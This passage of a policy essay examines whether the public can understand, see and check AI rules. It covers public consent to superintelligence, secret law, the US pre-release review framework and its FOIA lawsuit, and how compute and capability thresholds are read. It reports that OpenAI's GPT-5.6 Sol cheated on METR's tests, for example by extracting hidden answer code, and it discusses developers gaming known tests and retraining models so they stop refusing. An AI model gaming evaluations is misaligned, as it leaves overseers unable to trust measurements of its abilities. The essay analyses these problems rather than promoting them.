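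Pressure on a government can come from interested groups rather than from voters in general. *Why Comply?* (Dai, 2005) starts from the fact that international agreements create winners and losers within each country. In Dai's model, a government's decision to comply depends on how many votes the interested groups can influence and how well informed those groups are. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) makes the related argument that a ratified treaty gives campaigners something to cite in court and to organise around. The campaigners against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s are the obvious precedent for AI.

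People who stand to lose when their government complies can organise too, as Duck of Minerva (2013) noted in discussing another paper by Chaudoin. With AI, they would include the developers, who have more money and technical knowledge than any campaign group. The same post warns against reading too much into good compliance records, because governments tend to join agreements they would have kept anyway.

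All of this depends on the public learning of a breach. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, since people otherwise have no reliable way to learn how their leader's foreign policy turned out. In the Melbourne survey, awareness of AI rules was highest in China, but a Chinese citizen who knows a rule exists may never hear that her government broke it.

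### Public consent to superintelligence

In the arguments so far, public understanding is useful because it leads companies and governments to keep the rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement that made public agreement a condition of the rule itself. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the public has given its "strong" buy-in.

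The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice and included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) noted that the institute had also run a poll alongside the statement, which found general agreement with it. According to the discussion under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% did not want superhuman AI before it had proved safe, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development.

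The statement does not define strong buy-in. It gives no percentage and doesn't specify whether one country's public could agree on behalf of the rest, or what people would have to understand. Medical consent is a reasonable standard. A patient can agree to heart surgery without knowing how to perform it, but she should know what the surgeon intends to do, how likely it is to go wrong and what happens if she refuses. For superintelligence, people would need to know what the developer proposed to build, what the scientists agreed on and how confident they were, and who could stop the system if the safeguards failed.

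Buy-in requires people to have heard the proposal and accepted it. This is a higher standard than the publicity principle, the claim that a rule is unjust if it could not be openly declared to the people it affects. A rule could satisfy the publicity principle even if nobody had heard of it.

Today's opinion polls could not show this kind of consent, because their results can change so much with the wording. A government that wanted to lift the ban could commission a favourably worded poll and announce that it had public buy-in. The 64% in the institute's own poll is weak evidence of an informed judgement for the same reason. But supporters of the ban can answer that refusing takes less understanding than consenting. A patient may sensibly decline an operation because nobody has explained it to her, and the surgeon can't then operate on the ground that she is ill-informed.

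Critics can object that the condition may be too vague to write into law, because nobody could say when it had been met. They can also argue that it would give the public a veto it never had over electricity or aviation, and that a badly informed majority might use it to block medical advances that would save many lives, even after scientists had agreed that the system was safe. A government that did not ask its people could also build superintelligence first. Legislators could fix the vagueness by specifying a vote or a procedure. Competition between countries is harder to address, because a ban in one country would not protect anyone from a system built in another.

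The argument about scientific consensus is weaker than it looks. Although scientists can judge whether a system is likely to stay under control, they have no special authority to decide whether people should accept losing their jobs or living in a world where machines make most of the important decisions, even if the machines work as intended.

### Who needs to understand the rules

Only consent requires the whole public to understand the rules, and even then people may accept that a smaller group can decide on their behalf. Detecting violations requires an informed minority that includes engineers inside the companies, a few journalists and lawyers, and officials who can act on what they hear. Coordination between developers requires common knowledge among perhaps a dozen companies, and among their customers only if the threat of losing them is part of the penalty.

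Treaties fall in between. Organised groups can monitor a government and explain a breach, and to do so they have to understand the treaty in detail. Most voters don't need to know what the treaty says in advance, but they have to hear about a breach when it happens and care enough about AI to hold the breach against the government. Few Americans yet rank AI among their main concerns.

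## Can some of the rules justly be kept secret?

People can't consent to a rule they have never been allowed to read, and they can't report a breach of it. The US government nevertheless keeps its framework for reviewing frontier AI models before release secret, and officials have shown it only to selected companies. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether a government may keep its rules secret.

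### Why philosophers have wanted laws to be public

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for any policy that affects other people's rights. He argued that a policy is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat it, because the people affected would resist. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state could not announce this in advance, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the land.

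A policy that passes the test may still be unjust, as Kant pointed out, because a ruler with enough power could announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway. A policy can also pass without being announced, since the test requires only that the ruler could announce it.

Jeremy Bentham argued for actual publication in *An Essay on Political Tactics*, which he wrote around 1791. He thought members of an assembly do their duty better when the public watches them. He answered opponents who thought the public too ignorant to judge by saying that people will judge anyway, and that secrecy only makes them judge on worse evidence. He allowed exceptions, such as when publicity would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people.

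The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller treated publication as part of what makes something a law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex decides cases by a written code but keeps its contents a state secret. His subjects complain that they cannot know the rules by which he judges them. Fuller did not expect citizens to study every statute, but he argued that if one person in a hundred learns the rules of her trade, others can follow her example. Publication also lets people criticise the rules and notice when officials ignore them.

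John Rawls set a higher standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that in a just society everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else accepts them too. But this standard applies only to basic principles, such as equal liberty, so a society could meet it without publishing the questions in a safety test.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that moral rules could sometimes be kept secret. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) Sidgwick accepted that some acts have the best consequences only if they stay secret. So it could be right to do something privately, or to recommend it to a few people, even if recommending it openly would be wrong. He added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet.

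Bernard Williams later called this "Government House utilitarianism", the outlook of colonial officials who think they know better than the people they rule. The same complaint applies to AI policy. If only officials hold the evidence that secrecy does good, nobody else can correct them when they are wrong, or when secrecy only spares them embarrassment. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer nevertheless defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). Sidgwick's basic point is hard to deny in some cases, since publishing an accurate guide to evading a safety test could do real damage.

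In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson suggested a way to reconcile the two sides. He argued that a government may keep some things secret if the public has been able to debate the decision to do so. For example, citizens can know that the police use unmarked cars, and can vote for politicians who would abolish them, without knowing which cars they are.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

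The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen gave a more precise account of what a legal system might hide. In a 1984 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, he distinguished conduct rules, which tell people what to do, from decision rules, which tell officials how to judge what people did. He imagined a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so the lawmaker can send each group a different message.

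Duress is his best-known example. Under the conduct rule, which is addressed to the public, people must not commit crimes even under threat. Under the decision rule, which is addressed to judges, a defendant is excused if the threat was so serious that a reasonably firm person would have given in. If people knew about the excuse, some might give in to threats they could have resisted. In the imaginary society, only the judges hear about the excuse, so the lawmaker can deter crime and still be merciful.

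AI rules include both conduct rules and decision rules. SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own safety framework is a conduct rule. If California's Attorney General had an internal policy of ignoring breaches below a certain size, that would be a decision rule, and companies that learned of it could commit small breaches without penalty.

Decision rules, which tell officials how to judge a model, are hard to keep secret from everyone. Large companies hire lawyers who used to work for the regulator, so they are likely to learn a secret rule before a small competitor does. Decision rules also limit what officials may do, and a company that can't read the rule for judging its model can't tell whether an official applied it or favoured a rival. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest where knowing the rule would help people to cheat and somebody independent can still check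 that officials follow it.

### What secrecy can protect

Developers can adapt a model to a test they know in advance. Suppose a regulator has a pool of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a model would help with 100 of them. The regulator checks whether the model refuses 20 requests from the pool. If the regulator picks the 20 at random and the developer doesn't know which they are, the model has only about a 12% chance of refusing them all (0.9^20). If the developer knows the 20, it can train the model to refuse exactly those, and the model will pass every time while still helping with at least 80 other dangerous requests.

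But the regulator in this example needs to keep secret only which 20 requests it will use. It could publish the test's subjects, the number of requests, the pass mark and the method of selection, and the chance of passing would still be about 12%. It could also publish the requests afterwards and use new ones next time, as many examination boards do. Outside experts could then find out whether the test was any good.

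Developers can also evade a rule by staying just below its threshold. A developer could stop training 1% short of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, lose almost nothing in performance and avoid the law. Firms respond to thresholds this way in France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusually large number of firms have 49. A secret threshold would prevent this kind of evasion, but it would also prevent honest developers from planning for the rule.

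Some details could help people who want to cause harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. One kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which somebody could use directly. A general idea can also be dangerous, even without the details. In an attention hazard, the facts are already available, but the wrong people may learn from publicity that they are worth looking up.

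Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons shows how an attention hazard works. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (Cullison, 2004) describes a 1999 memo in which the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. A published AI test that named the most worrying steps in making a pathogen could similarly draw attention to those steps. But a rule that told developers to test for "help with biological weapons" would add little to what newspapers already print.

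News of a dangerous capability may also encourage rivals to develop it. If the US government announced that a model could break into well-defended networks, other governments would learn that such a model was possible and might spend more on building one. American officials faced a similar choice about what to disclose in 1945 with the Smyth Report, their public account of how the atomic bomb was made. The risk of encouraging rivals is a reason to be careful about publishing test results, but a much weaker reason to hide the testing procedure.

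### Secret stress tests for banks

Bank regulators have long experience with secret tests. In a stress test, a regulator uses a model to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession, and a bank that would lose too much has to hold more capital. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, analyses whether the regulator should reveal its model. Banks that know the model can buy assets that are riskier than it recognises, but if it is kept secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing the test.

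An example with invented numbers shows the second problem. Suppose a bank gains 3 from a sound loan if it then passes the test, and loses 6 if the loan makes it fail. If *q* is its chance of passing with the loan, the bank can expect to profit only when 3*q* is greater than 6(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above two thirds. A bank that puts its chance at 60% will refuse this sound loan, even though it might have passed under the regulator's model.

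The regulator could make the secret test easier until the bank put its chance of passing at 70%. The bank would then lend, but some banks with bad loans would also pass. Leitner and Williams found that some disclosure can still be the better policy, for instance when a shortage of capital at a bank would not do too much harm. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models, after banking groups sued over the secrecy.

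A developer that doesn't know how the government will judge its model faces the same uncertainty as the bank. It might hold back a useful medical model for fear of a bad result. But passing a model that could help to start an epidemic could do much more harm than passing a bank that is short of capital. On Leitner and Williams's reasoning, the greater harm strengthens the case for keeping the details of the most serious tests secret. It doesn't justify leaving developers to guess which subjects the tests cover.

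### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** It measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations and sets the level at which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
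- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether their model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to others. They can also help to select "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. It states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that the reviews would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

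Developers soon had a reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes this as the first use of that power against an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but companies deciding whether to volunteer for a review now knew that the government could impose such controls without their consent.

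Officials finished the framework by 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official declined to reveal its contents, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The next day officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They said the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

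Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Developers reportedly have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Officials told the industry that they might add these models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

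Critics came from both parties. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to run the reviews in public view. In September, 28 organisations signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages, but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also pointed out that Congress was drafting AI legislation without having seen the framework.

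Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that only big companies had read the rules. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review, because they didn't know enough about it.

The administration has given few reasons for the secrecy. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about the decision, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that repeated requests also went unanswered. Mitchell found two defences being offered, that national security was at stake and that the document was still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* adds the White House's argument that some tests could contain classified information.

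A defender of the administration could add that the framework is voluntary, so it is not a secret law of the kind King Rex wrote. They could also argue that officials can't publish a document for Americans without foreign intelligence services reading it the same day. Companies may tell the government more about a model's weaknesses if the process is confidential, and a new procedure may need a few months of private correction before lobbyists and campaigners start fighting over each sentence.

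The changing text is a weak reason for secrecy, since California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and every material change to them. The fact that the framework is voluntary is a stronger reason, but the reviews also affect people who never volunteered, such as a hospital that gets a powerful security tool weeks after its competitors because it isn't a trusted partner. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review, or even say that it took place.

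### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sent requests to four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms and names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the scheme, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued on 1 September, arguing that without these records Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review it, and an excluded company can't find out why.

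Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order disclosure by 30 September. It argued that publication after that date would be too late, because new models were already going through the reviews. California's legislators were also about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government required.

The government sent 132 pages of records in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the result as "very partly" revealing. In a court filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of documents. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

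The government refused in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises along with the attached index. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, claiming that it could not separate out any part for release.

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed | What kind of material is it? |
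|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged communications) | Probably conduct rules for developers, with some decision rules for reviewers |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 | Legal advice and internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) | Individual decisions and commercial data |

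As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions. Earlier cases suggest that the outcome will depend on how specific the government's reasons are. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, but within limits. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarises a decision in which a court rejected "little more than boilerplate language" about intelligence methods. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another court let the Commerce Department withhold proposals for its export blacklist because the department had identified specific harms.

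The privilege for presidential communications may be harder to defend. In 2013, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, a federal court in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive was unclassified and officials had distributed it widely within the government, and the judge objected to governing by "secret law". Officials have shown the AI framework even to people outside the government. But the foreign aid case did not involve a claim of national security, so the plaintiffs seeking the framework could win on the privilege and still lose on Exemption 1.

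### Which records have to be secret?

The risk that developers will game the tests is a weak reason to withhold the seven-page framework from the public. A developer can game a test only if it knows the test, and White House officials have briefed the large developers. Dan-Cohen's imaginary lawmaker, by contrast, hides decision rules from the people who could exploit them.

National security is a better reason, because it concerns foreign governments and criminals rather than developers. A framework might describe where officials keep an unreleased model, who can access it and what the security systems record, which would help a thief. But the government could black out those passages and publish the rest, such as how long a review lasts, what a developer has to submit and whether it can appeal. All seven pages may be too sensitive, as the letter claims, but that would be surprising, because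 officials had called the document's contents unclassified in August.

The messages to companies name the organisations that have early access to a powerful model, and hackers could use the names as a list of targets. The government also states that the names come from confidential customer lists. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the *criteria* for choosing partners. If officials published the criteria, a rejected hospital could at least argue that it met them, and the public could judge whether political favour played a part.

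Officials need to be able to ask lawyers for frank advice, so there is a case for withholding the draft order. But they could still state in a sentence or two which statute authorizes them to run the reviews, without revealing what the lawyers said to one another.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the classified benchmarks, which Protect Democracy did not request. They are decision rules, a developer could train a model to pass them, and they may describe methods of attack. The president also announced that they would be classified, which at least lets people object, as Thompson's standard requires. The order contained no such announcement about the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction in Mitchell's report, saying that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

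### Telling different people different amounts

A government that cannot safely publish a whole document can publish a redacted version, give the full text to a congressional committee, or delay publication until the information is no longer dangerous. For example, an August letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary.

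Congress may soon be able to insist on access to the framework. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. If members read the framework in private, they could check whether officials have the powers they claim, but a small developer would still not know what a review involves.

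Haydn Belfield (2025) considered the same problem for developers' own information in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to be open about how they manage risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield asked what these promises should mean before a company starts to train a frontier model.

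He listed eight kinds of information:

1. when training will start and finish;
2. how much computing power it will use;
3. what the training data contain, for example whether they include biological sequences;
4. how capable and how risky the company expects the model to be;
5. how the company will watch for surprises during training;
6. where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them;
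7. how the company protects the model from theft and sabotage;
8. who will test the model, and with how much time and support.

Security is the clearest case for telling some people more than others. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to governments. It is less clear whether the location of the computers should be secret. A published address might attract attackers, but the largest data centres are becoming so big that anyone with satellite images can find them.

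For most of the other items, he weighs commercial secrecy against public benefit without giving a final answer. Competitors could use a training schedule to guess a release date, for example, while schools and job centres could use it to prepare for the new model. His list does show an advantage of releasing several facts together. The computing power, training time and quantity of data should be roughly consistent with the capability the company predicts. If a company announced an enormous training run but predicted a modest model, outsiders would have reason to ask questions.

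A weakness of both Belfield's scheme and the Seoul promise is that the company makes the initial decision about which harms are out of proportion to the benefit. SB 53 deals with part of this problem by making developers describe and justify their redactions. A government that withholds its own rules has a similar conflict of interest, which is why the Freedom of Information Act lets a judge review the decision.

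The AI 2040 plan examines how far openness could go under an imagined agreement between the US and China to develop AI safely, in which each country can verify what the other is doing. It compares four arrangements. In the first three, developers still keep the weights of their models secret, because anyone who stole them could run the models. The authors estimated how much of the progress in AI algorithms would leak under each arrangement, but they describe the figures as very rough and do not claim to be security experts.

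| Arrangement | What people outside could learn | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all algorithms, code and experiments | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, possibly with redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside | About 14% |
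| A ban on large-scale AI research | No new research to disclose | No new algorithms to leak |

The authors prefer total research transparency. They accept that leaks would help anyone running a covert AI project, but they worry more that governments would regulate badly. Under the more secretive arrangements, a few officials would decide whether a system was safe, and many of the experts who could advise them would work for the regulated companies. If the research were public, independent scientists could look for mistakes in a company's safety argument. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties.

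If the estimates are roughly right, partial secrecy protects less than it seems to. Moving from algorithmic security to filtered transparency raises leakage by 33 percentage points, and full openness adds only another 20. Under filtered transparency the researchers go home, and the paper predicts that most algorithms will leak through what they remember. A government that accepted those leaks would give up much of the benefit of secrecy, while the public still could not examine the research.

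The plan also lists disadvantages. A company that had to publish every result might avoid safety experiments that could make it look bad. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the idea. It also depends heavily on the imagined agreement, because without one American developers would be handing their algorithms to competitors who had accepted no limits. Publishing the American review framework would be much less risky, because a rival could not learn how to train a model from instructions for submitting a finished one.

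## Why are the rules hard for a non-specialist to follow?

Most of the rules for advanced AI are public, but a citizen who reads one may not be able to tell which models it covers or whether a developer has followed it. Many of the rules depend on a threshold. A compute threshold applies once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. It is exact, but it doesn't measure danger. A capability threshold applies once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and even the people who test models often struggle to tell whether one has reached it.

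### Counting operations

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computers carry out about six operations per parameter (parameters are mostly the model's weights). About two of the six go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the weights. This gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

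Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. But it is below California's threshold of 10^26, so SB 53 does not classify it as a frontier model. The two thresholds look almost the same on the page, but California's is ten times higher.

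The units can also confuse people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* gives the 10^26 threshold in "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. The threshold is a total number of operations.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a frontier model, because developers often keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Someone who put 2 trillion into the formula would get 1.8 × 10^26 and conclude that SB 53 covers the model. Using 100 billion gives the right figure, 9 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

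Legislators set thresholds in computing operations because a developer can estimate them before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. The Federation of American Scientists noted that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2015 while benchmark scores rose steadily. But it warned that smaller models might become more capable, and suggested adjusting the threshold as training became more efficient. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given ability, a developer can match the abilities of an earlier 10^26-operation model with 5 × 10^25 operations and stay outside SB 53.

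The formula also leaves out later stages of training, in which developers might, for example, reward a model for solving programming problems. California's SB 53 counts these stages. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model used another 6 × 10^25 operations on them, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would apply. But the total counts all operations equally, and a small amount of training on computer security could add far more hacking ability than the same amount on general text.

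Neither threshold includes the computing used to run the finished model. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 5% of attempts. A user who can pay for 100 independent attempts, and can tell which one worked, has an over 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100).

The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and this may take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to a hobbyist who did this, whatever the model could do, because she would not have $500 million in revenue.

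These gaps matter less if the threshold only determines which developers have to test their models, as it does in the EU. A rough threshold is enough for that, because the tests come afterwards. But a citizen can easily misread the threshold as a line between dangerous models and safe ones.

### A capability threshold, from wording to decision

Capability thresholds are closer to what people actually fear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has one for AI that automates AI research. The company's concern is that such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as new weapons, develop very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

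- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs;
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

For the second case to apply, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a large part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

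Even the word "double" can be misread. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. A reader who doubled 9 would get 18. Doubling the rate of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. The February version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April after readers raised the problem.

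This wording comes with no fixed test. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Some evidence came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

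This finding does not show that Anthropic had met the threshold, because METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, when AI may already have been helping with the research. It also does not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. Anthropic had redacted much of the report, partly to keep rivals from learning how to go faster, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

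Anthropic's decision followed within days. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and it warned in the 2 November version of its prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold (Playtech.ro, *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). On 9 November it published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which assessed, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

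Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference depends on the word "expect" in the policy. Someone who had read only one of the two documents could have been wrong about whether Anthropic had crossed its own line.

Readers can also easily misunderstand what happens when this threshold is reached. Anthropic plans, among other things, to carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The policy lists more demanding measures in a separate column, but these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

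### One test with three results

A test with a numerical score can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model often cheated, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

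| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has some justification. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. Excluding such attempts avoids guessing how the model would have done without cheating, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Someone who worries about AI escaping human control might count them as successes, because finding a way around the rules is one of the abilities they fear.

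METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots. METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A citizen who knew the threshold and the three numbers could not have reached that conclusion without METR's judgement.

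OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

The three numbers came from one organisation, so they are evidence of uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had similar trouble. The analyst could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether an earlier model, o1-preview, met the company's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

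In February Anthropic (2026) described its thresholds as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Developers also have more powerful models by the time such studies end.

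### Long documents and vague words

The companies' documents are long, and a reader may need several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses a single threat, misaligned models, from page 17 to at least page 83. The company's policy is much shorter, but it refers readers to a separate roadmap for safety goals and to the risk reports for current safeguards, and it leaves legal duties to other documents.

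Researchers have mostly studied what the frameworks contain rather than how readable they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding comparison for a young industry. But a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

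Stelling and colleagues' findings about wording matter most to an ordinary reader. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A promise to "consider" a pause is easy to understand but hard for a company to break. The researchers concluded that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

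Companies have a reason to be vague. They are writing rules for abilities that no model has yet shown, and a precise rule could turn out to be wrong. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that risk management in aviation and nuclear power uses explicit numerical limits on risk, which AI frameworks typically lack.

### Rules that change after people learn them

Anthropic's promise to pause was probably the easiest part of any company framework to remember. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise lasted through several revisions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

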